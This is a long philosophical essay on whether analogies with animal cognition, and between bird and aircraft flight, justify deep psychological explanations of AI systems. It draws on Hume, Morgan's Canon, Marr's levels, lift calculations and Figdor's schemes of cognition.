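# Whether the analogy with animal cognition justifies deep psychological explanations of AI systems

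## Psychological explanation of animals and of AI systems

A western scrub jay hides food in many places and comes back for it days later. A chatbot leaves nuts out of a recipe because the user mentioned an allergy in a conversation the week before. People say that both the bird and the chatbot remember. Scientists have long explained animal behavior by attributing it to memory, reasoning and other capacities that psychologists first described in humans. Researchers now apply the same vocabulary, and often the same tests, to artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether a word like "remember" explains the same thing in both cases.

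Comparative cognition is the study of the mental capacities of different species and the mechanisms behind their behaviour. The field has expanded from primates to crows, octopuses and bees, and some researchers would now add computers. This expansion rests on the idea that many structurally different systems can have cognition if their parts are arranged in the right way, which *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) calls the "cognition thesis". The thesis does not specify which arrangements are right, so it does not settle whether any particular AI system has cognition.

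A deep psychological explanation attributes a system's behaviour to the same kind of inner state or process that explains such behaviour in humans or animals. A shallow psychological description uses a psychological term to summarise and predict behaviour, with no claim about the inner process. The philosopher Henry Shevlin draws a related distinction between deep and shallow psychological concepts. For the jay, the deep explanation is that the bird keeps an inner record of what it hid and where, which guides its search.

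As a shallow description, "the chatbot remembers the allergy" is hard to fault. It summarizes a pattern in which what the user mentions one week affects the answers of the next, and anyone who relies on it will mostly predict correctly. As a deep explanation, it is a claim about what happens in between. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three places where a chatbot's information can be held. The context window, the stretch of text that the underlying model processes at one time, serves as working memory. Long-term knowledge is held in the model's weights, the numerical parameters that change only with further training. The software around the model can add external storage, such as logs of past conversations, and retrieve information from it when something seems relevant. The recipe case most likely involves external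 storage, with a program finding a stored line about an allergy and adding it to the context window together with the new request.

That looks more like reading a note than remembering. But the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook that its owner reliably consults can play the same role as biological memory, and should count as part of the owner's cognition. So deciding whether the chatbot remembers requires knowing how it works and also deciding which features of the process make something a memory.

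Conversation makes it easy to slide from the shallow use to the deep one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists "memory-like personalization" among the features that can make computation look like understanding or care. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) states that most current AI systems match natural cognition in their output but generate it through internal mechanisms that differ from those of humans. This generalisation is plausible, but it leaves open how large the difference is for a given capacity and whether it matters.

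### The argument from analogy

Nobody observes a jay's memory directly. The usual route to it is an argument from analogy:

1. Humans do B because they have M.
2. The other system also does B.
3. So the other system probably has M.

Here B is a piece of behaviour, such as returning to where one left something, and M is a mental state or process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form of the argument, in which two things resemble each other in known respects, one has a further feature, and so the other has that feature "or some feature similar to" it. Much of the dispute about animals and machines is over this similarity. Something in the jay or the chatbot has the function that memory has in us, and the parties disagree about whether it is similar enough to be called memory.

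The classic statement of the analogy is in *Of the reason of animals*, a section of the Scottish philosopher David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Hume argued that we know reason guides us when we fit means to ends, so when we see animals do the same "in millions of instances", we cannot help believing in "a like cause". He also used the analogy to test theories of the human mind. If people and animals share a mental operation, the same hypothesis must explain it in both, so a theory that requires more subtlety than an animal or a small child is capable of must be false.

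Hume could be so confident because he claimed little about the inner cause, M, and the analogy supports a modest claim more easily than an ambitious one. A dog hears anger in its master's voice and expects a beating because beatings have followed that tone before. If the sequence changes, the dog's expectations change too. Hume called this custom, and thought that human reasoning about matters of fact was custom as well.

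Even so, the argument has a well-known weakness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* points out that very different processes can cause similar behaviour. Toy robotic dogs, computers and radios all do things that people do when they have vivid ideas before their minds, but few people would conclude that a radio has such ideas.

In *Of the Reason of Animals*, a chapter of *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume held that an analogy has force "in proportion to the degree of similarity and resemblance". In his example, anatomists who have proved that blood circulates in a frog or a fish may presume that it circulates in all animals. Later philosophers found that one cannot simply count resemblances, because some have no bearing on the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on analogy borrows an example from Peter Achinstein: "has the same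 colour as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Despite this resemblance, the fact that swans of one colour tend to flock together is no evidence that congruent line segments come in groups.

Accounts since the 1960s therefore look at how the features are related within each case. Mary Hesse required a causal link between the known similarities and the feature being inferred, and no known difference between the cases in anything essential to that link. Paul Bartha's 2010 account requires a clear connection in the source case between the shared features and the feature being inferred, and reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target case, with no critical difference to prevent it.

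Both conditions are in doubt here. Psychologists do not fully agree on what connects M to B, even in humans. Buckner notes in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* that concepts such as episodic memory (memory for particular past events) are still unsettled in human psychology. A chatbot also differs from a jay in a way that may well be critical, because it learned its behaviour from text written by people who do have episodic memory.

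An analogy can also be used more modestly, to show that a hypothesis is worth testing. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a synthetic compound, meperidine, resembled morphine chemically and made the tails of mice curve into an S, an effect that only morphine had produced before. He conjectured that it might also relieve pain, and trials on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally people showed that it did. Over some decades, comparative cognition came to use analogies in much the same way.

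### From anecdote to controlled test

Charles Darwin gave the analogy a biological basis. If humans descend from other animals, we should expect their minds as well as their bodies to be continuous with those of other animals. Darwin held that the difference between the human mind and that of the higher animals "is one of degree and not of kind" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition*, 2021). His evidence was often weak. His friend George Romanes went further in *Animal Intelligence* (1882), which includes stories of scorpions attempting suicide and foxes taking revenge after a failed hunt, according to an essay in the magazine Asterisk. Each story has the same form as the argument above, and nothing in it rules out another cause.

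The horse Clever Hans showed in the early 1900s that behaviour can have a different cause from the one it suggests. Hans tapped out the answers to sums with a hoof, and his owner sincerely believed the horse could do arithmetic. An investigation found that Hans was instead responding to unconscious cues in the questioner's posture and face.

Conwy Lloyd Morgan, a founder of comparative psychology, proposed the rule, now called Morgan's Canon, that we must not explain an action by "higher psychological processes" if we can fairly explain it by processes that stand "lower in the scale of psychological evolution and development". Buckner distinguishes two readings of the Canon. On the strong reading, which many psychologists adopt, we should assume the lower process until someone proves that only a higher one can explain the action. On the weaker reading, a result that both processes could explain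 supports neither, and we should stay agnostic.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* reviews several philosophical objections to the strong reading. Different authors have used "higher" to mean conscious, conceptual or simply non-associative. Simplicity is also an unreliable guide, because an explanation can be simple in one respect (few kinds of process) and complicated in another (many separate rules). Simon Fitzpatrick and Grant Goodrich argue that Morgan appealed to evolution rather than simplicity. He reasoned that higher faculties evolve out of lower ones and so must be rarer in nature. If that is the justification, it does not extend to language models, which have no place on an evolutionary scale. The weaker reading does not depend on such a scale, so it applies to machines unchanged.

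Behaviourism was the more drastic response. In 1913 John Watson urged psychologists to stop referring to consciousness and to study only what they could observe and measure. B. F. Skinner, who worked with rats that pressed levers for food, wrote in 1938 that he expected rats and people to differ only in complexity and verbal behaviour. The experiments were well controlled, but they made complicated behaviour hard to notice. From 1960, Jane Goodall's reports of chimpanzees fishing for termites with sticks, and later work on birds, brought back mental explanations. Noam Chomsky's hostile 1959 review of Skinner's *Verbal Behavior* had a similar effect in linguistics.

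Researchers test psychological explanations of animal behaviour against rival explanations. The most common rival is associative learning, in which an animal comes to link two stimuli or repeats behaviour that has been rewarded. Researchers look for circumstances in which the explanations predict different behaviour, then vary those circumstances while holding others steady. For example, crows drop nuts onto roads and collect the cracked ones. They may have learned that cars crack nuts, or the habit of dropping nuts from a height may have evolved before there were cars. Researchers can compare how often crows drop nuts when a car is approaching and when the road is empty, keeping season, time of day and distance from the nut trees the same. If the cars make no difference, the explanation that crows have learned that cars crack nuts loses its support.

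Such tests rarely settle the argument, because an ingenious critic can find an associative explanation for almost any result afterwards, and different mechanisms may produce the same behaviour. Alex Taylor and colleagues therefore proposed in 2022 that researchers look beyond success to "signatures", the characteristic errors, limits and biases of a process. Two systems that pass the same test may fail in different ways. Voudouris and colleagues give the example of image-recognition networks that matched or beat people at naming objects but failed badly on pictures with alterations too small for a human to see. The networks had relied mostly on textures and other surface features, a Clever Hans effect that was not apparent from their success rate alone.

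### Levels of explanation

"The same kind of process" can mean several things, which the vision scientist David Marr's book *Vision* (1982) helps to distinguish. Marr held that an information-processing system can be explained at three levels. The computational level describes what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level describes the representations it uses and the steps it takes, and the implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps.

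When a schoolchild, an abacus user and a pocket calculator add 27 and 15, they all do the same thing at the computational level, which is to turn two numbers into their sum. The child adds the units, writes 2 and carries 1; the abacus user moves beads; and the calculator works in binary. Their algorithms therefore differ to varying degrees, and the three have almost nothing in common physically.

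A shallow description needs agreement only in behaviour, but a deep explanation needs further agreement, and the natural place to look for it is the algorithmic level. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that this is the only proper place. They reason that if a capacity is defined partly by its physical make-up, a silicon computer lacks it by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. This is a fair point about method, but someone who thinks that biology matters to what a memory is will reply that the definition is what is in dispute.

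Even at the algorithmic level, very different processes can produce a correct answer. Van Duijn and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nikankin and colleagues, which found that language models did arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many local routines that each handled a narrow numerical pattern. Schoolchildren do not learn to add this way. A lookup table of memorised sums would be even further from what we mean by being able to add, because it could not answer a sum missing from the table.

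### Competence and performance

A test score measures performance, but psychologists usually want to know about competence. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or fail from nerves despite knowing the subject. Millière and Rathkopf define both terms without presupposing a human subject. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

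Animals have failed many tests because of how the experiment was designed rather than because they lacked the ability being tested. Dogs, for example, seemed to lack object permanence, the ability to keep track of hidden things, because they did badly when a researcher moved a treat behind a screen inside a container and left it there. But the container had distracted them, and several other measures suggest that dogs do have the ability. The way language models process text has caused similar problems. They read it in tokens, chunks of characters that often occur together, so "100" may be a single unit. Earlier models struggled to add long numbers partly for this reason, and Voudouris and colleagues note that they did much better when researchers reduced the tokenization problem.

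The way a model is tested also affects how capable it appears. Hu and Frank (2024) compared two tests of whether a model is sensitive to English grammar. In one, they asked the model which of two sentences is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". In the other, they measured directly which sentence the model assigned a higher probability. The direct measure often gave better results. Answering a question about grammar is an extra task, and a model can fail at it even if it is quite sensitive to grammar.

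Anthropomorphism is crediting a nonhuman with human-like capacities without enough evidence. Anthropocentric bias is the opposite error of denying it a capacity because it does not show or produce that capacity in the way humans do. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers use the distinction between competence and performance almost exclusively to explain away language models' successes, and seldom to explain their failures. But people who defend the models' capacities can also misuse the distinction, by blaming every failure on some outside factor.

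Webb and colleagues found in 2023 that a language model could match people at analogies between strings of letters. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, the scores fell, and they concluded that the model lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting, which such models do poorly. The scores alone don't show whether the model failed because it can't reason by analogy in general or because it counts poorly. Independent evidence that counting was the obstacle would have to come from further tests or from examining the inside of the model.

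### How engineers build and train a language model

Most of the AI systems in this debate are language models, and how they are made bears directly on the analogy. Engineers start with a neural network, a very large arrangement of simple numerical operations, and give its parameters random values. They then have the network predict each token in a vast body of text, often trillions of tokens long, from the ones before it. An automatic procedure adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. This pretraining raises the sum, over all positions i, of log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ), where uᵢ is the token at position i, k is the number of earlier tokens the network takes into account, and Θ stands for its parameters. The resulting model can continue any text but does not yet work well as an assistant.

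Further training on examples of instructions and good answers turns a language model into an assistant. In a later stage, people or another model judge which of several answers is best, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they prefer. For mathematics and programming, an automatic checker can give the reward, e.g. +1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one.

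Pretraining rewards a language model for producing what a human writer would have produced, whereas a jay's ancestors gained nothing by resembling humans who remember. We should therefore expect human-like output from a well-trained model whatever goes on inside it, which makes the second step of the argument from analogy weaker evidence for the conclusion. The conclusion could still be true, because one good way to predict text is to keep track of what the text is about.

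Research has found that small models can predict well with or without an accurate model of their domain. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity, and when they altered this internal board, the predicted moves became legal for the altered board. Vafa and colleagues (2024) studied models that had learned from taxi rides in Manhattan and predicted the next turn almost perfectly. Unusual but valid detours ruined the models' performance, and when the researchers reconstructed a street map from the predictions, it was full of impossible streets. Van Duijn and colleagues attribute the difference to how much of each domain the training data covered, since random Othello games reach all parts of the game while sensible taxi routes leave out most of the possibilities.

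It is also somewhat unclear what the subject of an experiment is. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) observes that system instructions, safety training and added memory can all substantially change an AI system's apparent psychological profile, and concludes that some psychological constructs may transfer with modification while others may mislead. In the recipe example, the model would have included the nuts if it had not had its store of old conversations.

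### Three positions

On one view, memory, belief and similar concepts belong to living minds, and it is a mistake to apply them to a machine in the same sense, however well the machine performs. On the opposing view, these concepts name capacities that physically very different systems can have, so an AI system with the right kind of process has those capacities too. On a third view, psychological words can serve as shallow descriptions that help summarize and predict what AI systems do, but they do not give deep explanations of it.

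The parties disagree partly about whether success on a task designed for humans or animals is evidence of the same ability or only of the same output. They also disagree about how alike two mechanisms must be, and at which of Marr's levels, for one concept to apply to both. Finally, they disagree about whether the origin of a language model's abilities counts against it, since they come from training on human text, while a jay's come from evolution and the bird's own life.

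## What bird flight and aircraft flight have in common

Writers on AI have long compared thinking machines with flying machines. An aircraft flies without feathers or flapping, so a computer may be able to remember without anything like a brain. But nobody can learn how a bird's muscles work by studying a jet engine, and we may likewise be unable to learn about memory from a computer that does well on a memory test. Flight is worth examining in detail because physicists understand it well enough for us to check which conclusions about a bird follow from facts about an aircraft.

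### How writers on AI use the comparison

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing argued that answering the question "Can machines think?" from the ordinary use of the words would mean settling it by opinion poll, which he thought absurd. He replaced the question with a game, now called the Turing test, in which a machine answers a judge in writing and tries to pass for a human.

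In *The threats to computing science*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1984) dismissed Turing's question of whether machines can think as "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". The line is part of a complaint that the founders of computing had confused the field, John von Neumann with wild analogies between computers and brains and Turing with his question. It is easily misread as a defence of machine intelligence, on the grounds that only a pedant would deny that submarines swim. But Dijkstra wanted his colleagues to stop describing machines in psychological terms, and in another talk, *Computing Science*, he called the anthropomorphizing of inanimate objects a sign of professional immaturity.

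In the section *What Is AI?* of their widely used AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig use the flight comparison to explain why researchers have put little effort into passing the Turing test. They write that engineers achieved artificial flight once they stopped imitating birds and turned to wind tunnels and aerodynamics. They add that no aeronautics textbook defines the field's goal as making machines that fly "so exactly like pigeons that they can fool even ...".

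The most developed version of this analogy is in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), by the computer scientists Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford. They point out that the early inventors who gave their machines beaks and flapping wings were being reasonable, because nobody knew which features of a bird mattered and copying as many as possible was a sensible way to find out. The Wright brothers did better by treating lift, stability, control and the ratio of power to weight as separate problems. The idea of the airfoil, the shape that gives a wing its lift, came from experiments with artificial flyers, because a real bird's wing is too complex and flexible to suggest it. Once engineers had the idea, they could see that a gull's wing is an airfoil too. Hayes and Ford compare psychology to the study of natural flight, AI to aeronautical engineering, and computer science to the aerodynamic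 theory that serves both. Ford (2019) suggested that computation may be "the air that provides lift for the wings of thought".

*When Planes Fly Better than Birds* (Banerjee, 2025) applies the comparison to recent systems such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It argues from their success that high performance does not require human-like reasoning. It concludes that designers should imitate human thought where that helps people understand and trust a system, and are otherwise free to depart from it. This advice concerns design, but the argument also matters for explanation, because if a system can perform well without human-like reasoning, its good performance is only weak evidence that it reasons as people do.

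In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, the linguists Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) draw that conclusion in reply to a claim that language models refute Noam Chomsky's approach to language. They argue that although we know how to build jets and not birds, we should not conclude that birds burn jet fuel. They borrow a second example from Guest and Martin, in which two clocks look the same from the outside but one is digital and the other analog. A person who has opened only the digital clock would be wrong to assume that the other works the same way. Kodner and colleagues hold that a model's human-like behaviour supports the model only once we have independent evidence that it works as people do.

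These arguments are more compatible than they look, because they all rely on multiple realisation, in which different physical systems produce the same capacity. Russell and Norvig agree with Kodner and colleagues that aircraft really do fly, but by a different mechanism from birds. Russell and Norvig stress the flight, while Kodner and colleagues stress the difference in mechanism. How widely either point applies depends on what birds and aircraft share.

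### One lift equation for a pigeon and an airliner

A wing holds a bird or an aircraft up by pushing air down. Tennekes (2009), in *The Simple Science of Flight*, derives the size of the force from Newton's laws. Each second, a wing meets a mass of air proportional to the air's density, the wing's area and its speed. For a cruising Boeing 747, this is about 40 tonnes a second. The wing deflects the air downwards at a speed that grows with the wing's own speed and with its angle of attack, the tilt of the wing relative to the oncoming air. The upward force on the wing, called lift, equals the downward momentum it gives the air each second. Because a faster wing both meets more air each second and pushes it down faster, a wing that moves twice as fast at the same angle gets four times the lift.

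Engineers write this as

L = ½ρv²SC_L

where

- L is the lift, in newtons (a newton is roughly the weight of 100 grams);
- ρ is the density of the air, in kilograms per cubic metre;
- v is the speed of the wing relative to the air, in metres per second;
- S is the area of the wings seen from above, in square metres;
- C_L is the lift coefficient, a number without units.

The lift coefficient accounts for all the factors affecting lift that the equation's other symbols leave out. NASA's *Lift Equation* lists these factors as the shape of the body, its inclination to the flow, and the viscosity and compressibility of the air.

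In level flight the lift must equal the weight W, so we can replace L with W and solve for the speed:

v = √(2W / ρSC_L)

Tennekes takes 6 degrees as a reasonable average angle of attack for anything that flies long distances at cruising speed. In his simplified formula, this corresponds to a lift coefficient of 0.6. His example of an airliner is a Boeing 747-200 halfway through an intercontinental flight, at an altitude of 12 kilometres, where the air is a quarter as dense as at sea level.

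In *Power Requirements for Horizontal Flight in the Pigeon Columba Livia*, Pennycuick (1968) studied pigeons that had learned to fly in a wind tunnel. He worked with a 400-gram bird, and his figures imply a wingspan of about 67 centimetres. If we roughly assume that the wings average 9 centimetres from front to back, their area is about 0.06 square metres.

| | Pigeon | Boeing 747-200 |
|---|---|---|
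| Weight, W | 3.9 N | 3,000,000 N |
| Wing area, S | 0.06 m² | 511 m² |
| Air density, ρ | 1.25 kg/m³ | 0.3125 kg/m³ |
| Lift coefficient, C_L | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Calculated speed, v | 13 m/s (47 km/h) | 250 m/s (900 km/h) |
| Actual cruising speed | 13–18 m/s | 250 m/s |

For the pigeon, 2W is 7.8 and ρSC_L is 0.045. Dividing the first by the second gives 173, and the square root of that is a speed of about 13 metres per second. The same formula gives 250 metres per second for the airliner, which is about 770,000 times as heavy as the pigeon and flies 19 times as fast.

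The pigeon's calculated speed is at the bottom of the range Pennycuick cites for homing pigeons. He estimated that a pigeon flies furthest per gram of fat at 16 metres per second, at which its lift coefficient would be about 0.4 instead of 0.6. Tennekes also reports that many birds on migration fly faster than his formula predicts, near the limit of their muscles.

The equation alone is poor evidence that birds and aircraft have much in common, because some value of C_L makes it true for any weight, area and speed. The better evidence is that C_L behaves similarly for bird and aircraft wings. It rises with the angle of attack up to about 15 degrees. Beyond that the wing stalls, meaning that air no longer flows smoothly over the top, lift drops and drag increases sharply. Many birds stall on purpose just before landing to lose speed, and Tennekes recommends watching pigeons do it on a rooftop.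 Someone who had studied stalling only in aircraft could predict that a gliding pigeon would lose lift if it tilted its wings too steeply.

The theory also connects flyers of different sizes. If we double every dimension of a gull, its wing area increases fourfold and its weight eightfold. Each square metre of wing must then carry twice the load, and the bird must fly about 1.4 times as fast. Tennekes plots weight against wing loading for flyers from the fruit fly to the 747, and both the starling and the 747 lie close to the line this reasoning predicts.

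Birds and aircraft can even have similar ranges. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2008) use stored energy, drag and gravity to estimate that a 747 can fly about 10,000 kilometres, and give the actual maximum for one version, the 747-400, as 13,450 kilometres. By then, a bar-tailed godwit, a wading bird, had flown 11,570 kilometres nonstop between Alaska and New Zealand. The ranges are similar partly because body fat stores nearly as much energy per kilogram as kerosene.

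### Flapping, muscles, perching and growth

A pigeon's wings provide both lift and thrust, whereas an airliner gets its thrust from its engines. Pennycuick therefore adapted the theory of helicopters, which also use their whole lifting surface to propel themselves. The tip of a flapping wing moves much faster than the part near the shoulder, so he could not use a single speed in the lift equation. He divided each wing into 32 strips, each a centimetre wide, and had a computer calculate the airflow and forces for each strip.

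The calculation in the table treats the pigeon as gliding, which is a fair approximation for fast cruising but not for low speeds. Pennycuick estimated that a hovering pigeon needs a lift coefficient of about 2.8, far above what a gliding pigeon can reach. So even what we learn from aircraft about stalling does not apply to everything a pigeon does with its wings.

A more useful quantity for flapping is the Strouhal number, St = fA/v, where f is the number of wingbeats per second, A is the distance the wingtip travels from top to bottom, and v is the forward speed. Graham Taylor, Robert Nudds and Adrian Thomas reported in 2003 that cruising animals mostly keep this number between 0.2 and 0.4, a range in which flapping produces thrust efficiently. Pennycuick's pigeons beat their wings about six times a second when flying at 9 metres per second. With a wingtip movement of roughly 45 centimetres,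 that gives a Strouhal number of about 0.3.

An airliner's wings do not beat, so its Strouhal number in this sense is zero, and we can't infer anything about its thrust from the animals' range. The same range does apply to dolphins and many fish. A pigeon's thrust therefore has more in common with a dolphin's than with an airliner's, even though the English word "fly" covers both the pigeon and the airliner.

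Muscle power limits how birds can fly and how large they can grow. Pennycuick calculated that a pigeon needs 8.7 watts at its most economical speed, 11.5 watts to hover and about 20 watts to climb vertically at take-off. It can cruise for hours but hover for only a few seconds, because hovering uses energy faster than its oxygen intake can supply. According to Tennekes, a flapping bird's flight muscles deliver about 20 watts per kilogram of body weight, but the power it needs rises with its weight multiplied by its speed. Heavier birds have to fly faster, so they run out of spare power, and swans do not grow much beyond 11 kilograms. Someone who knew only about airliners would have no reason to expect this limit.

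Hayes and Ford doubted that an aeroplane would ever land on the branch of a tree or scoop a swimming fish from the sea. Engineers have since built small robots that can perch, but an airliner still needs a runway. Whether planes fly "better" than birds, as in Banerjee's title, depends on whether the task is to carry 400 passengers across an ocean or to land on a small perch.

A pigeon's wing grows from a bud in the embryo, and the bird replaces its feathers when it moults. Factory workers assemble an airliner's wing from finished parts. Animal wings also differ in origin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a bat's wing consists of extended digits, a bird's evolved from a forelimb and an insect's is an outgrowth of the exoskeleton. These wings do the same job because they share features such as rigidity.

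### What a shared word allows us to infer

If something flies on wings, and is neither very small nor hovering, we can infer that lift balances its weight in level flight. We can also infer that in air of a quarter the density it must fly twice as fast to stay level with its wings at the same angle to the airflow, and that it will stall if that angle becomes too steep. We cannot infer whether it has muscles, what it uses for fuel, or how it came to have wings.

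The way air flows over a wing justifies these inferences, and they fail for things that fly without that kind of flow. A hot-air balloon flies but cannot stall, because it has no wings. A fruit fly has wings, but air behaves differently at its size. Tennekes compares its flight to swimming in syrup, and it flies at about a third of the speed that his diagram suggests. The aerodynamics of ordinary wings covers a pigeon and a 747 but not a fruit fly, so being an animal or a machine does not determine whether it applies.

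Kodner and colleagues are right that birds do not burn jet fuel, and that nobody should infer that they do from the fact that birds and jets both fly. They also write that we do not turn to jets when we want to understand how a bird propels itself. But Pennycuick did turn to helicopters, and doing so improved his account of the pigeon. The inference about jet fuel fails because birds and aircraft do not share a fuel, but an inference from aircraft to birds about stalling would have been sound.

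The same holds for the chatbot that leaves out the nuts. We may say that it remembers the allergy, but whether we can expect it to forget gradually or confuse similar conversations depends on what else its storage has in common with human memory.

The choice of words is also a separate question from the facts. Russell and Norvig contrast "Can machines fly?" with "Can machines swim?" in the chapter *Philosophical Foundations* of a 2003 edition of their textbook. Most English speakers answer yes to the first and no to the second, because "swim" has come to mean moving through water by moving parts of one's body, while "fly" has no such restriction. In Russian, the equivalent of "swim" does apply to ships. These differences in usage don't change the resistance a submarine meets from the water, so naval engineers can ignore them.

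Russell and Norvig suggest that "think" is a similar case, in which English speakers have not yet settled on a usage. This is partly convincing, and it supports Dijkstra's impatience. But the English rule for "swim" includes a claim about how something moves. Someone who says that submarines don't swim, meaning that they have propellers and no fins, has said something true about submarines. We can drop the verb and still ask how a submarine moves, just as we can stop arguing over "remember" and still ask what happens inside the chatbot.

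"Fly" is like a shallow concept, and "swim", at least in English, is more like a deep one. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, counts belief and desire as shallow because they are less sensitive to how a system works inside. For many psychological words, it is unclear which of the two verbs they resemble, and speakers may use the same word in both ways.

Sometimes origin matters too. Russell and Norvig note that chemists accept artificial urea as urea because it has the right physical properties. But a chemically perfect copy of Château Latour would not be Château Latour, because it wasn't made in the right place in the right way. They think convention decides which cases are like urea and which are like wine. For flight there is a better answer than convention, because lift depends on a wing's present shape and motion, not its history. We can be confident of this only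 because we have a theory of lift.

### Psychology without an aerodynamics

Aerodynamics shows that lift depends on the angle of the wing and does not require feathers. Psychology has no agreed theory that separates the essential features of memory from the incidental ones in this way. The chatbot's record of the allergy is stored outside the language model. This may be irrelevant, like an aircraft's lack of feathers, or it may mean that a different mechanism is at work, like a balloon's lack of wings. We have no equation that we could apply to measurements of a jay and a chatbot to find out.

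Hayes and Ford would answer that computation is the missing theory, and the study of natural minds does share a computational vocabulary with AI. But computation is a very broad common basis. A pocket calculator also computes, yet it has nothing like a jay's memory of where it hid its food. Saying that jays and chatbots both compute is a bit like saying that birds and aircraft both obey Newton's laws, which is also true of falling stones. Tennekes derives cruising speeds from Newton's laws only by applying them to wings. A comparable theory of memory would have to specify which kinds of computation count as remembering, and the parties disagree about that.

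Another candidate is computational learning theory, the mathematical study of what a learner can learn from given data with limited time and memory. Kodner and colleagues, who appeal to it for a different purpose, compare its results to the conservation of energy. These results apply to children and machines alike. But limits on learning don't explain how a particular learner learns, just as the conservation of energy implies that a bird must eat but doesn't explain how it stays in the air.

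Banerjee concedes that the analogy with flight may mislead, because flight obeys well-understood physical laws whereas intelligence is more closely tied to goals, values and contexts. This is a bigger problem for explanation than for engineering. An engineer can test whether a system works without having a theory, but explaining the system by analogy with an animal requires knowing which similarities matter, and a successful test does not show which ones do.

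The gap may not be permanent. According to Hayes and Ford, aerodynamics advanced rapidly only once researchers had artificial flyers to experiment on, and AI systems could help psychology in a similar way, since researchers can inspect and alter them far more freely than they can a brain. But for now, the comparison with flight cannot settle whether a chatbot's memory is to ours what an aircraft's wing is to a bird's wing, or what a jet engine is to a bird's muscles.

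## The view that psychological concepts belong to living minds

Biologists class a bat's wing and a whale's flipper as forelimbs, although one is used for flying and the other for steering, because both animals inherited them from a common ancestor. They don't need anything like the lift equation to do this. Some philosophers think psychologists should classify mental capacities by ancestry too. Memory would then be a trait of living things, and a machine that did everything a remembering animal does would still have something other than memory.

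### Three definitions of cognition

People who disagree about which animals, plants or machines have minds often use different definitions. In *What Are We Talking About When We Talk About Cognition?*, the philosopher Carrie Figdor (2023) describes three conceptual schemes, which she calls human, cybernetic and phylogenetic cognition.

Under the human scheme, our own abilities are the standard. A jay has episodic memory only if what goes on in the jay is similar enough to what goes on in a person recalling a past event. Ludwig Wittgenstein held that we can attribute sensations, sight or consciousness only to living people and to "what resembles (behaves like) a living human being". The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker defend the scheme on this basis. Others who use it allow animals a lesser or "proto-" version of a human ability. Figdor points out that nobody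 treats the senses like this. In *What Could Cognition Be, If Not Human Cognition?* (2022), she notes that pigeons can judge the distance of things in the sky without a reference point on land, which people cannot do, yet we don't conclude that human vision is less than full vision.

The cybernetic scheme comes from early computer science and Norbert Wiener's work on control systems. In this scheme, cognition is information processing by a system that uses feedback to pursue its goals. The system can be made of anything, a principle known as medium-independence. Figdor takes a definition of memory that fits this scheme from the biologists František Baluška and Michael Levin. They define memory as a change in a system's internal structure that is caused by experience, depends on the stimulus, and affects how the system responds later. A person, a bacterium and a chatbot that has stored a note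 about an allergy all meet this definition. The neurobiologist J. Z. Young could therefore regard a computer as "just another experimental animal". But the definition is too broad to distinguish a jay's memory of hiding a particular worm from a simple habit, and Figdor observes that the scheme has no concept of episodic memory.

Figdor borrows the phylogenetic scheme's distinction between characters and phenotypes from evolutionary biology (phylogeny is the history of descent that connects species). A character is a trait that biologists define across species, and a phenotype is the form it takes in one of them. For example, the forelimb is a character common to the tetrapods, the four-limbed vertebrates and their descendants, and human arms, bat wings and dolphin flippers are phenotypes of it. Biologists defined this character by features such as the limb's position on the body and what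 it develops from in the embryo, setting aside what each animal does with it.

Resemblance is a poor guide to whether two phenotypes belong to the same character. Figdor (2024), in *Individuating Cognitive Characters*, gives the example of the narwhal's tusk, which is as much a canine tooth as the small pointed ones in a human mouth, and which nobody calls a proto-canine. She wants psychologists to treat reasoning and memory the same way, with the human form as one of several possible phenotypes.

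The psychologist Endel Tulving argued in 2005 that true episodic memory requires being conscious of reliving one's own past, and that only humans have it. Nicola Clayton and James Russell replied in 2009 with a less human-centered requirement, that an animal must re-experience the event from the viewpoint it had at the time. By their definition, a jay could have real episodic memory in its own way, but it might also have none.

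The table shows how the schemes apply to three cases. Figdor herself discusses the jays and plants, but the phylogenetic entry for AI systems is inferred from her definitions.

| | Human scheme | Cybernetic scheme | Phylogenetic scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodic memory in jays | At best something similar | Jays have memory; no concept of episodic memory | Open to research |
| Cognition in plants | No | Yes | Open to research |
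| Cognition in AI systems | At best something similar | Yes, if the system uses feedback to guide its behaviour | Outside the scheme |

### Why a machine has no place on the tree

The phylogenetic scheme sorts the traits of species, and all known species belong to one tree of descent. Engineers build new language models from older ones, but that lineage is separate from the one that includes jays and people. A model and a jay therefore have no common ancestor from which both could have inherited memory.

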